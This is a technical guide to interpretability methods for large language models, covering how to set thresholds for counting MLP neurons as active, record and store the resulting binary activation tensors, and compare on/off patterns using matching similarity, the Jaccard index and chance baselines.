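*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) counts a neuron as activated if removing it alone changes the model's output embedding by at least a set amount. Unlike CETT for a single layer, this test includes effects through later layers. It limits the error from removing any one off neuron, but not the error from removing them all together, which may be large even if each neuron's effect is small.

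### How many neurons are on in recent models

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of activations whose absolute values add up to at least a share *p* of the layer's total. In the example, the total is 5.68, so with *p* = 0.8 the on neurons must add up to at least 4.54. Neurons 1 and 2 are enough, because they add up to 5. The share kept is related to the error but does not determine it, because the vectors the neurons add can cancel or reinforce each other.

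Szatkowski and colleagues lowered *p* gradually to find the largest share of activations they could set to zero while keeping at least 99% of the model's average accuracy on nine tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, this share was 52%. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 50% in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 74% in the largest (27 billion). Further training to follow instructions raised the largest model's share to 84%. The share doesn't always rise with size, since it was 72% in Qwen2.5 14B and 66% in Qwen2.5 32B.

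The table gives the share of neurons on. Luo and colleagues' figures are estimates of where the share would settle with unlimited training data.

| Model | Activation function | Neurons off may cause | Share on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Mistral models | SiLU | no error | about 99.9% | Stanford |
| Nemotron-H-8B | squared ReLU | no error | 7% | *BitSparse* |
| Test models, 0.1B to 1.2B | SiLU | 1% higher perplexity | 38–41% | Luo and colleagues |
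| Test models, 0.1B to 2.4B | ReLU | 1% higher perplexity | 6–8% | Luo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SiLU | 1% lower accuracy | 48% | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | GELU | 1% lower accuracy | 26% | Szatkowski and colleagues |

The activation function makes a large difference even when the error limit is the same. Luo and colleagues also found that more training data lowered the share of neurons that were on in ReLU models and raised it in SiLU models.

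The share of neurons counted as off also depends on which number is tested. When Szatkowski and colleagues applied their rule to Llama 3.1 8B, they could drop 52% of the activations but only 28% of the gate values. A report that half the neurons were off is therefore hard to interpret unless it also states the tested number and the error limit.

The kind of text affects the error too. Szatkowski and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens. They could drop 83% of its activations on questions about everyday physics, but only 51% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. A threshold that causes a 1% loss on encyclopedia articles may cause a larger loss on computer code.

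Top-p also works poorly when a few activations are much larger than the rest. If the example had a sixth neuron with an activation of 100, that activation alone would exceed 80% of the total, and the other five neurons would be off. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that such large activations explain some unusually high shares of off neurons in the gates of Gemma 3 27B.

### The top k neurons

A top-k rule ranks the neurons and counts the *k* highest as on. In the example, *k* = 2 turns on neurons 1 and 2. This rule fixes the number of neurons that are on but lets the error vary. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) applies a mask that keeps *k* of *n* activations, so by definition a share of $1 - k/n$ is off. At a token where three neurons write equally strongly, *k* = 2 would still exclude one of them.

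Neuron Agreement Decoding, Chen and colleagues' method for choosing between sampled answers, uses a top-k rule in two steps. At each generated token, it takes the 64 neurons with the highest contribution scores in each layer. It then keeps the 500 highest-scoring of these candidates across all layers. Qwen3-4B, the basis for two of the models they tested, has 36 layers and about 350,000 MLP neurons, so the first step selects 2,304 candidates and the second marks about 0.14% of all neurons as on.

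The first step saves computation, and the result is the same as ranking every neuron in the model unless a single layer contains more than 64 of the top 500.

Because *k* is fixed, 500 neurons are on at every token, whether it is a comma or the last digit of a difficult calculation, so the count carries no information. Tokens can differ only in which neurons are on and how those neurons are spread over the layers, with anything from 0 to 64 in each layer.

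A count becomes informative once the researcher pools several tokens. If 500 neurons are on at each token, the number of different neurons that are on at least once over 32 tokens can range from 500, if the same ones are on every time, to 16,000, if none repeats. Chen and colleagues pool tokens this way when they count neurons for correct and for incorrect answers.

They also tried a second limit that kept only the top *k* contributions over a whole answer. The counts for correct and incorrect answers became easier to tell apart as *k* rose from 2,000 to 200,000 and were easiest to tell apart with no second limit, so a strict threshold can hide a difference between them.

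### A separate threshold for each neuron

A neuron's resting value is its usual value when the text contains nothing it responds to. Some neurons have a nonzero resting value, although the rules so far mostly treat it as zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, looked for resting values by sorting each neuron's values over a dataset into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest bin. Most neurons had their peak near zero, but a minority did not, and one example had two peaks, neither at zero.

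They then replaced half of Mistral 7B's neurons with constants. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% when they set each neuron to its own peak, and to 48.0% when they set them all to zero. But in RoBERTa, an older model, setting neurons to zero worked better than using their peaks when they replaced 90% of them, at 11.2% against 6.4%. These neurons were in attention and had no activation function, so the results only suggest what to expect in an MLP.

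Chua and colleagues found the same thing in MLPs. In Falcon-7B, which uses GELU, activations in many layers peaked away from zero, especially in deeper layers. The shape of GELU probably explains this. The curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, so inputs between −1.2 and −0.4 give outputs between about −0.17 and −0.14. A neuron whose input is usually in that range will usually output a small negative value.

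The researchers subtracted the peak value from the activations before applying a threshold, which let them set more activations to zero for the same 1% relative loss in task performance. The share of activations set to zero rose from 30.5% to 50.3% in Falcon-7B and from 12.7% to 57.4% in MPT-7B, another GELU model. They didn't subtract the peak in gated MLPs because it was already near zero. They used one value for a whole layer, so their results don't show how much a separate value for each neuron would add.

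Subtracting a resting value doesn't change what the MLP computes. If $r_j$ is the resting value of neuron *j*, then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j (a_j - r_j)\,v_j + \Big(\sum_j r_j v_j + b_{\mathrm{out}}\Big)$$

The part in large brackets is the same at every token. A neuron at rest contributes only to this constant, so it makes sense to record the neuron as off even if its activation is far from zero.

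The threshold can also depend on how much each neuron usually varies. With $s_j$ as the neuron's standard deviation and *c* as a number such as 2, the rule is

$$\text{neuron } j \text{ is on if } |a_j - r_j| > c\,s_j$$

Suppose a neuron rests at 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. At an activation of 1.9, it is on under a fixed threshold of 0.1 but off under a rule that counts standard deviations from the resting value, because 1.9 is normal for it. The standard-deviation rule can also mark a neuron as on when it adds very little to the output. For example, a neuron that rests at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01 is on under this rule at an activation of 0.05, though it is off under the fixed threshold. A researcher who cares about the effect on the output should therefore also require a minimum output magnitude.

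A related rule sets each neuron's threshold at a percentile of its own activations. If a neuron counts as on when its activation is in its own top 5%, every neuron is on for 5% of the sample's tokens. In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues used an extreme version, counting neurons whose outputs exceeded their training maximum.

Per-neuron percentile thresholds fix how often each neuron is on, but they don't fix how many neurons are on at a given token or how large the error is. They are useful for finding tokens where a neuron behaves unusually. However, they erase differences in firing rate between neurons, so a neuron that is active on most tokens is recorded as on just as often as one that is nearly always silent.

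### What changes when the threshold moves

Balogh used five thresholds to repeat his analysis of the seven neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, Layer 11, that are usually on and the eighth that tends to fire when they are off. The last column shows how many percentage points the eighth neuron's firing rate falls from tokens where none of the seven is on to tokens where all seven are.

| Threshold | Mean firing rate of the seven | Firing rate of the eighth | Fall in the eighth's rate |
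|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.2% | 13.1% | 96.4 |
| 0.05 | 77.2% | 12.2% | 95.9 |
| 0.1 | 74.5% | 11.3% | 94.3 |
| 0.5 | 50.9% | 7.9% | 66.3 |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 6.2% | 23.0 |

At every threshold, the eighth neuron fired less often with each additional one of the seven that was on. Balogh's argument depends on this ordering, so the choice of 0.1 doesn't affect it. The numbers vary much more with the threshold. The seven neurons are "usually on" at a threshold of 0.1, but at 1.0 they are off on about three-quarters of tokens. The contrast also shrinks to a quarter of its size, probably because a token where all seven have an activation of 0.8, for example, now counts as having none on.

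Balogh also reports that the eighth neuron and the others became more mutually exclusive as the threshold rose. Among tokens where at least one neuron of a pair fired, the share where only one did rose from 94.1% to 99.3%. But neurons that fire less often also fire together less often by chance. If they fired independently at the average rates in the table, the share would still rise from about 87% to 95%. The observed shares are higher than chance throughout, but the lower firing rates alone would produce most of the increase.

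Balogh picked the eight neurons by comparing firing rates at a threshold of 0.1. These eight keep their ordering at other thresholds, but the results don't show whether a search at 1.0 would have found the same eight.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for six models. It selects the neurons with the highest positive attribution scores for each task, then uses the Jaccard index to measure how much the selections overlap. With the top 0.05% of neurons, the selections overlapped 5.4 times as much for tasks from the same domain as for tasks from different domains. With the top 5%, the ratio was only 1.4. The difference between same-domain and different-domain overlap was statistically significant at every threshold tested (*p* < 0.0001).

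Loosening the threshold moves the ratio towards 1. The paper attributes this to the less specialised neurons that a looser threshold lets in, which many tasks share. Chance overlap has the same effect, because it also grows as the threshold loosens. Two random selections of 5% from the same pool have a Jaccard index of about 0.026, compared with 0.00025 for two selections of 0.05%.

In both studies, the qualitative finding was robust to the choice of threshold, but the size of the effect was not. Balogh found that the eighth neuron fires less when more of the seven are on, and this held at every threshold Balogh tried. The 74.5% figure for the share of tokens on which the seven fire applies to only one of those thresholds, so the threshold should always be reported with it.

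### Choosing and reporting a threshold

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Decide what has to stay fixed. To compare which neurons are on, with equal numbers at each token, use top-k. To compare how many are on, use an error limit or a percentile threshold for each layer. To find tokens at which individual neurons behave unusually, use a threshold for each neuron.
2. Plot the tested number for every layer and for a sample of individual neurons, using text similar to the text under study. Look for peaks away from zero and for a few enormous values.
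3. Set the threshold on separate text, before looking at the main result. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tried several top-k rules and kept the one that did best in its own experiment, which was the top five neurons in each layer. Choosing in this way can make an effect look stronger than it is.
4. Run the model with the off neurons set to zero, or to their resting values if the rule uses them, and measure the rise in perplexity. Do this even for a fixed or top-k threshold, because neither controls the error.
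5. Repeat the main analysis with thresholds well below and well above the chosen one, including any step that selects neurons. For a fixed value of 0.1, the range from 0.01 to 1.0 is a reasonable start. For top-k, try a tenth of *k* and ten times *k*.
6. Report the tested number, the rule, the threshold in each layer, the text used to set it, the share of neurons on in each layer, the rise in perplexity, and the results at the other thresholds.

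Here is a made-up example of such a report: "A neuron is on if its output magnitude exceeds its layer's threshold. We set the thresholds on 100,000 tokens of news text so that zeroing all off neurons raised perplexity by 1%. On the test texts, perplexity rose by 1.4% and 43% of neurons were on, ranging from 31% in layer 2 to 58% in layer 30. Halving or doubling the thresholds did not change the sign of the difference between the two groups of texts, but its size varied from 2 to 7 percentage points."

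## Building, storing and summarising the binary tensor

Once a researcher has chosen a value to test and a threshold, each neuron gets one bit per token. The researcher then collects the bits from a running model, stores them and summarises them in a readable form. Some choices at this stage, such as which tokens to include, also affect the results.

### The activation state

Yu and colleagues define the activation state as a tensor with three directions. For a model with *L* layers and *h* neurons per layer, and a text of *T* tokens,

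$$B \in \{0,1\}^{L \times T \times h}$$

where $B_{l,t,j}$ is 1 if neuron *j* of layer *l* is on at token *t*, and 0 otherwise. Their definition gives neither the tested number nor the threshold, so anyone repeating the work has to find both elsewhere.

Fixing the token gives *L* × *h* bits, the activation pattern at that token. Fixing the layer gives a *T* × *h* table of which neurons in that layer were on at each token. Fixing only *j* gives nothing useful, because neuron 7 of layer 1 and neuron 7 of layer 2 have separate weights and share only a number. The order of neurons within a layer is also arbitrary, so comparing the tensors of two separately trained models position by position is meaningless, even if the tensors have the same shape.

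### Recording the bits

The hook has to go where the number being tested appears. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) lists the modules in the Hugging Face version of Llama 3 8B, where each MLP has four parts named `gate_proj`, `up_proj`, `act_fn` and `down_proj`. The gate value is the output of `act_fn`, and the neuron activation is the input to `down_proj`. Zhou (2026) attached hooks to the inputs of the down projections in *FearCaut-Qwen*, a study of a model that takes images as well as text.

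For a test of output magnitude, the procedure is:

```
for each layer l:
    attach a hook to the input of layer l's down_proj:
        a    = incoming activations            # one row per token, h columns
        bits = abs(a) * column_length[l] > threshold[l]
        append pack(bits) to B[l]              # 8 bits per byte
run the model on the text
remove the hooks
save B, the token numbers, a label for each token, and the thresholds
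```

The program computes the lengths of the layer's output columns once and stores them in `column_length[l]`. `pack` puts eight bits into each byte, so the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 become the number 177. Packing is easy to forget, and without it the record is eight times larger, because common numerical libraries use a whole byte for each true-or-false value.

### One new slice per token

Attention in a standard language model is causal, so each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. A token's activations and bits therefore stay the same when later tokens arrive, and generating a token only adds one slice to the tensor. Most programs also keep the intermediate attention results for earlier tokens, so the hook receives the whole prompt in the first call and a single row in each later call. The procedure therefore appends to *B* instead of overwriting it.

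The full tensor changes shape with every new token, so a researcher can't directly compare the state after 400 tokens with the state after 401. Yu and colleagues instead compare slices, which always have the same size.

Old slices usually stay fixed, but there are exceptions. Rounding can differ slightly when the program processes a token alone instead of with others, which may flip a bit whose underlying value is very close to the threshold. A rule that ranks contributions over a whole answer can mark a neuron as off at token 10 because of contributions at token 500. LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens, lets every position receive information from every other, so each step can change all the bits and needs a new tensor.

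Researchers can also easily misalign slices and tokens by one position. The slice at token *t* comes from processing token *t*, and the model uses that computation to predict token *t* + 1. The slice used to predict the first generated token is therefore the one at the last prompt token. The last generated token has no slice unless the researcher also runs it through the model. Chen and colleagues assign each set of neurons to the token it produced, so their set for token *t* comes from the slice at token *t* − 1.

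### How much space it takes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the size of Llama 3 8B as 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. One slice therefore has

$$32 \times 14{,}336 = 458{,}752 \text{ bits} = 57{,}344 \text{ bytes}$$

The model normally runs with 16-bit numbers, so storing the activations themselves would take 917,504 bytes per token. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) shows the same precision in its configuration of the model's successor, Llama 3.1 8B.

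| Format | Bytes per token | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit activations | 917,504 | 917.5 MB |
| Bits, one per byte | 458,752 | 458.8 MB |
| Bits, packed | 57,344 | 57.3 MB |
| List of 500 on neurons, 4 bytes each | 2,000 | 2.0 MB |

Even the packed record is much larger than the text. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, so 1,000 tokens are about 4 kilobytes of text, and the packed bits take up nearly 15,000 times as much space. A list of the neurons that are on is smaller than the packed bits only if fewer than 1 in 32 neurons are on. A list therefore suits a strict top-k rule but not a zero threshold on the gate value, which turned on about a third of the neurons in the models described earlier.

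Chen and colleagues say their method needs little computation, but they name storage as a limitation and suggest packed bits as a remedy. One of their models produced 55.2 million tokens when it answered 60 competition maths problems 64 times each. Storing one bit per token for each of its roughly 350,000 MLP neurons would take 2.4 terabytes. Listing 500 neurons per token would take 110 gigabytes. One packed record per 32 tokens, with a 1 for every neuron that was on at least once in that stretch, would take about 75 gigabytes.

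Some questions can be answered without the tensor. Zhou's program updated a running mean and variance for each neuron as it processed each image, and kept the raw values only for three layers and for 24 images, to check the running figures. With binary activations, one counter per neuron is enough to compute firing rates. For Llama 3 8B, these counters take 1.8 megabytes, regardless of the text's length.

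The main drawback of storing only bits is that they can't be re-thresholded later, so a researcher who plans to try five thresholds should apply them all during the same run. An activation that passes a high threshold also passes the lower ones, so each neuron has only six possible outcomes, which fit in three bits. This takes 172,032 bytes per token, less than a fifth of the space needed for 16-bit values.

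### Which tokens to count

#### Prompt or generated text

The prompt is often longer than the answer, so it can dominate an average over tokens. In *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models*, Mu, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave models the same sentence in several languages at once and measured the share of neurons with a positive activation-function output as the models translated it. They counted only output tokens because adding languages makes the prompt longer, and they did not want its length to affect the result.

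A longer prompt can change the average share of neurons that are on, even if the shares for prompt tokens and generated tokens stay the same. Suppose 30% of neurons are on at every prompt token and 26% at every generated token, and the answer has 50 tokens. The average over all tokens is 28% with a 50-token prompt and 29.2% with a 200-token prompt. The differences that Mu and colleagues report are often smaller than this 1.2-point difference. For example, adding five worked examples to a German-to-English prompt lowered the share in Qwen-14B from 28.7% to 28.5%.

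They also argue that only the neurons at output tokens contribute directly to the output. This is less convincing, because the last prompt token directly produces the first word of the answer, and earlier prompt tokens affect the answer through attention. A study of how a model processes a question would need the prompt slices.

#### Special tokens and padding

Llama 3 puts the same special token at the start of every text. With causal attention, this token receives information only from itself, so its slice is identical for every text, apart from rounding. The slices for any fixed instructions at the start of a prompt are also identical across prompts, apart from rounding. Including these slices makes unrelated texts look more alike than they are, especially if the texts are short.

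To run several texts together, a program pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. An attention mask stops real tokens from using the padding, but the MLPs still process it and the hooks record bits for it. If a batch contains one text of 100 tokens and one of 40, padding takes up 60 of the 200 positions. The safest approach is to record everything and label each token as prompt, generated, special or padding, so that the researcher can choose later which tokens to include.

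#### One position or all

Many studies use a single position to represent a whole text, and results can depend heavily on which one. Zhou showed a model photographs and asked it to label each one as happiness, sadness, fear or neutral. Zhou then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct label from the model's internal values at each layer. The probe used the residual stream rather than on/off states, but the problem is the same. In layer 0, the probe scored 0.661 at the first token of the model's answer and 0.250, the score expected from guessing, at the last token of the prompt.

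The probe scored highly on the first layer because it only had to tell the answer words apart. By the first answer token, the model has already produced its answer, and that token is part of its input. The high score therefore doesn't mean that the first layer recognises emotions. Zhou concludes that the probe was detecting the model's output, and uses the last prompt token for the main analyses, which has the same form for every photograph and comes before any answer.

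On/off patterns at an answer token also depend on the word itself. If a model answers "yes" to one question and "no" to another, many neurons in early layers will differ because the words differ. A researcher who wants to know what the model had computed before it answered should use the last prompt token. One token's slice can't show how the state develops over a long answer, though, and a search for repetition needs the slice of every generated token.

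### Neurons that the model never computed

In a mixture-of-experts model, most neurons have no value at a given token, whereas everything so far assumes that each neuron has one. Each MLP is divided into blocks called experts, and a small network called the router chooses a few of them for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports that the router chooses a quarter of the experts in Mixtral-8x7B and about 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 94% of the expert neurons in the Qwen model therefore have no activation at any given token, because the model doesn't compute one.

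In a mixture-of-experts model, each neuron needs an expert number as well as a layer and a position, and the tensor needs a third label, "not computed". An expert's neurons are either all computed or all skipped, so one extra bit per expert at each token is enough to store this label. Recording is harder because a hook inside an expert usually receives only the tokens that the router sent there. The program must also save the router's choices to match each row to its token.

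Writing 0 for these neurons mixes two different facts. Consider two neurons that are each on at 45 of 1,000 tokens:

| | Expert chosen at | Neuron on at | Firing rate, all tokens | Firing rate, expert chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | 60 tokens | 45 tokens | 4.5% | 75% |
| Neuron Q | 600 tokens | 45 tokens | 4.5% | 7.5% |

Neuron P fires on most of the tokens that reach it and neuron Q on a minority of those that reach it, but both have a firing rate of 4.5% if the tensor also uses 0 to mean "not computed". Herbst and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only tokens that the router sent to the expert under study.

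Herbst and colleagues point out that a chosen expert's output may still be close to zero, and *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) found that most gate values inside chosen experts are very small. "Off" is therefore common even among the neurons that the model computes.

For a neuron in a skipped expert, 0 is the right value when measuring how much the neuron writes to the residual stream, because a skipped expert adds nothing to it. *Beyond Benchmarks* multiplies each neuron's contribution by the router's weight for its expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each neuron's output magnitude by the router's weight, which it sets to 0 for skipped experts, and combines the results over all tokens in a set of texts. A neuron can then score highly because it responds strongly or because the router often chooses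 its expert.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues checked how much this mattered in six models. Experts with an unusually large share of the neurons important for a subject, such as medicine, also tended to receive more tokens on that subject, with a median correlation of 0.37 to 0.67 depending on the model. When the researchers divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert had received, the medians fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. Much of the original correlation therefore seems to reflect how often the router used each expert, but some of it remains.

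They also compared two samples of text on the same subject, which shared 58–74% of their top-scoring neurons. Picking neurons at random from the same experts, in the same numbers, would have given an overlap 22 to 40 percentage points lower, so the samples matched in their individual neurons as well as in their experts.

### Firing rates, counts and unions

A tensor with hundreds of millions of bits is too large to read, so most papers report a summary. The toy tensor below has two layers, three tokens and four neurons per layer, and every neuron is computed. Each group of four digits gives the states of neurons 1 to 4 in order.

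| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Token 3 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 |

Adding up the bits in different directions gives two summaries, the firing rate of each neuron and the count for each layer at each token:

$$\mathrm{rate}_{l,j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} B_{l,t,j}, \qquad \mathrm{count}_{l,t} = \sum_{j} B_{l,t,j}$$

The firing rates are 1, 1/3, 0 and 2/3 in layer 1, and 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in layer 2. They show how often each neuron fires, but not when it fires or which neurons fire together. In layer 1, neuron 2 is on exactly when neuron 4 is off. If neuron 2 had fired at token 1 instead of token 2, its rate would still be 1/3, but it would have fired together with neuron 4. Firing rates alone could not have revealed the neuron Balogh describes in GPT-2 Small, which fires mostly when seven others are off.

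The counts are 2, 2 and 2 in layer 1, and 1, 2 and 1 in layer 2. They keep the order of the tokens but don't show which neurons fired. Layer 1's count stays constant, although its set of active neurons changes at token 2 and changes back at token 3. Averaging the counts over tokens loses the order too. Mu and colleagues kept the number of times each neuron fired as well as the average share. This mattered because, with more languages in the prompt, the average fell while the most commonly used neurons fired more often.

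The third summary is the union, the set of neurons that are on at least once:

$$U = \{(l,j) : B_{l,t,j} = 1 \text{ for at least one } t\}$$

In this example, the union contains neurons 1, 2 and 4 of layer 1 and neurons 1, 2 and 3 of layer 2, which is six of the eight. It records which neurons fired but not how often, so neuron 1 of layer 1, which is on at every token, counts the same as neuron 3 of layer 2, which is on once.

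A union can only grow as the text gets longer. In the toy tensor, it has three neurons after the first token, five after the second and six after the third. If each neuron had an independent 1% chance of firing on each token, the union would contain about 27% of neurons after 32 tokens and 95% after 300. A longer answer will usually have a larger union, whatever its quality, so comparisons should use the same number of tokens.

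Chen and colleagues take the union over each stretch of 32 tokens and then combine these unions, which they describe as a finer-grained version of the original definition. The final set is the same as a single union over all tokens, because both contain every neuron that is on at least once in the answer. Working in steps is useful because it makes the union so far available after every 32 tokens, before the answer is complete.

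## Measuring how similar two on/off states are

A researcher can check whether a model has returned to an earlier state by comparing two slices of the tensor. The similarity score is simple to compute, but it is easy to misread because two unrelated slices can agree on most of their bits.

### Matching similarity and the Jaccard index

The first two tokens of the toy tensor have these slices:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
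|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |

Two neurons are on at both tokens, one only at token 1, two only at token 2, and three at neither. Li, Li and Yu (2022), in *Searching Similarity Measure for Binarized Neural Networks*, note that most similarity measures for binary vectors are functions of these four counts. With $n_{11}$, $n_{10}$, $n_{01}$ and $n_{00}$ for the counts in that order, and *N* for their total, matching similarity *M* and the Jaccard index *J* are

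$$M = \frac{n_{11} + n_{00}}{N}, \qquad J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11} + n_{10} + n_{01}}$$

Here *M* is 5/8 = 0.625 and *J* is 2/5 = 0.4. The Hamming distance is the number of differing bits, $n_{10} + n_{01}$, which is 3 here. Yu and colleagues use matching similarity, which equals $1 - (n_{10} + n_{01})/N$.

Some other measures change only the weight of the differing bits. The Dice coefficient, for example, is the Jaccard index with each differing bit counted as half. It gives 0.57 here and always ranks pairs in the same order as the Jaccard index.

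### When shared zeros should count

Matching similarity and the Jaccard index can rank pairs in opposite orders. The pairs below come from a layer with 100 neurons.

| | On in each pattern | On in both | Differing bits | Matching | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair X | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pair Y | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Pair X has the higher matching similarity, although its two patterns have no active neuron in common. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare species lists. *Spatiotemporal shifts in floristic composition under afforestation and climate variability*, a survey of plants at sacred sites in Makkah, uses the Jaccard index because the index leaves out species missing from both lists.

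Shared zeros should get little weight if "off" is the default state. With a top-k rule that turns on 500 of 350,000 neurons, two patterns that share no on neurons still match on 99.7% of bits, so the Jaccard index, which ignores shared zeros, is much easier to read. Both measures rank pairs in the same order because every pattern has the same number of on neurons.

The Jaccard index ignores neurons that are off at both tokens, but this shared state is informative when a neuron is usually on. For example, Balogh found seven neurons in GPT-2 Small that are usually active. When all seven are off at two tokens, the tokens have something unusual in common.

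Matching similarity is also safer when "on" and "off" are arbitrary labels, as they are for the sign of an activation in a gated MLP. Flipping the signs of a neuron's up and output weights reverses its bit at both tokens, so matching bits still match. The Jaccard index changes, because a shared 0 becomes a shared 1.

A mixture-of-experts model skips some neurons at each token, and a similarity measure can either leave them out or count them as zeros. Leaving them out restricts the comparison to neurons that the model computed at both tokens. Counting them as zeros makes the similarity also depend on whether the router chose the same experts.

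### One score for every pair of tokens

Because all slices have the same size, Yu and colleagues can compare every token with every other. For a text of *T* tokens, this gives a *T* × *T* matrix whose entry $S_{ij}$ is the matching similarity between tokens *i* and *j* over all layers. For the toy tensor, the matrix is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
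| Token 2 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Token 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 |

Generating another token adds one row and one column to the matrix without changing the existing entries. Neuroscientists use the same kind of matrix for recordings of living neurons, and *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* lists this property as one of its advantages. Texts of different lengths can also be compared. For example, texts of 300 and 500 tokens give a 300 × 500 matrix.

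### Fast computation

The matrix is symmetric and its diagonal is always 1, so a text of 2,000 tokens needs 1,999,000 comparisons. With packed bits, each comparison takes two cheap operations. XOR returns 1 wherever two bits differ, and a population count, or popcount, adds up the 1s:

```
token 1            10010100
token 2            11000110
token 1 XOR 2      01010010    popcount 3    matching = 1 - 3/8
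token 1 AND 2      10000100    popcount 2
token 1 OR  2      11010110    popcount 5    Jaccard  = 2/5
```

A slice of Llama 3 8B fills 7,168 blocks of 64 bits, and a processor handles a whole block at once. The full matrix for 2,000 tokens takes about 14 billion block operations, which should take seconds. XNOR, the opposite of XOR, counts matching bits directly, but it also counts any unused bits at the end of the last block as matches. XOR avoids this error as long as the unused bits are all 0 and the program divides by the true number of neurons.

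On a graphics card, a matrix product may be more convenient. If *X* is a table of bits with one row per token, $XX^{\top}$ contains $n_{11}$ for every pair of tokens, and the other counts follow from the number of neurons on at each token. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) computed overlaps this way across 10 million tokens, loading the data in pieces because it did not fit in memory.

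*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) compares very long patterns using MinHash, which estimates the Jaccard index from short summaries. MinHash puts the positions in a random order, records each pattern's first "on" position, and repeats this with many orders. The share of orders in which two patterns have the same first "on" position is the estimate of their Jaccard index. With 1,000 orders, the standard error is at most 0.016.

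### Chance agreement

Suppose a neuron fires at a share *p* of tokens. At two unrelated tokens, it is on at both with probability $p^2$ and off at both with probability $(1-p)^2$. Chance agreement is the sum of these two probabilities, averaged over all neurons:

$$M_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[p_j^2 + (1-p_j)^2\big]$$

If every neuron fires on 10% of tokens, $M_0$ is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, so two unrelated patterns match on 82% of their bits.

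For the Jaccard index, the relevant probabilities are $p^2$ for being on at both tokens and $2p - p^2$ for being on at one or both. The expected index is therefore about

$$J_0 = \frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{\sum_j (2p_j - p_j^2)}$$

At 10%, this is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* that the formula is exact when all positions have the same rate and at least one is on. This is because each position that is on in one or both patterns has the same chance of being on in both, however many such positions there are.

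Unequal firing rates raise chance agreement. If $\bar{p}$ is the average rate and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the rates across neurons, the formula for $M_0$ becomes

$$M_0 = 1 - 2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The last row of this table has the same average rate as the second:

| Firing rates | Matching by chance | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons 10% | 0.82 | 0.05 |
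| All neurons 25.5% | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Half 1%, half 50% | 0.74 | 0.32 |

To work out chance agreement, a researcher needs to know how often each neuron is on. These rates vary, so raw scores from different models aren't comparable. In the test models of Luo and colleagues, about 7% of neurons were on with ReLU and about 40% with SiLU. Even if all neurons in a model fired equally often, two unrelated tokens would match on 87% of bits in the ReLU model and 52% in the SiLU model. A score of 0.80 would be below chance in the ReLU model and well above chance in the SiLU model. Raw scores also aren't comparable between two layers of one model, or between two thresholds applied to the same layer.

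Chemists have found the same thing with molecules, which they describe by binary "fingerprints" of structural features. *Activity-relevant similarity values for fingerprints and implications for similarity searching* looked for the Jaccard index above which pairs of compounds with the same biological activity become much more common than random pairs, and found that it was about 0.8 for one standard fingerprint and 0.3 for another.

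### The best match among many tokens

Yu and colleagues reduce the matrix to one number per token, its highest similarity to any other token. Their formula also includes the token itself, which would make every result 1, but their description excludes it. Taking the highest of many scores raises the baseline again, because some unrelated tokens match better than average by chance.

Suppose the similarity between unrelated tokens has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The expected maximum then depends on how many tokens there are to compare with:

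| Other tokens | Expected maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.820 |
| 10 | 0.851 |
| 100 | 0.870 |
| 1,000 | 0.885 |

Longer texts therefore get higher scores even if nothing in them repeats. The scores rise slowly with length, so in this example length alone could not explain a gap as large as the one Yu and colleagues report, from 0.85 for ordinary text to 0.95 for looping text.

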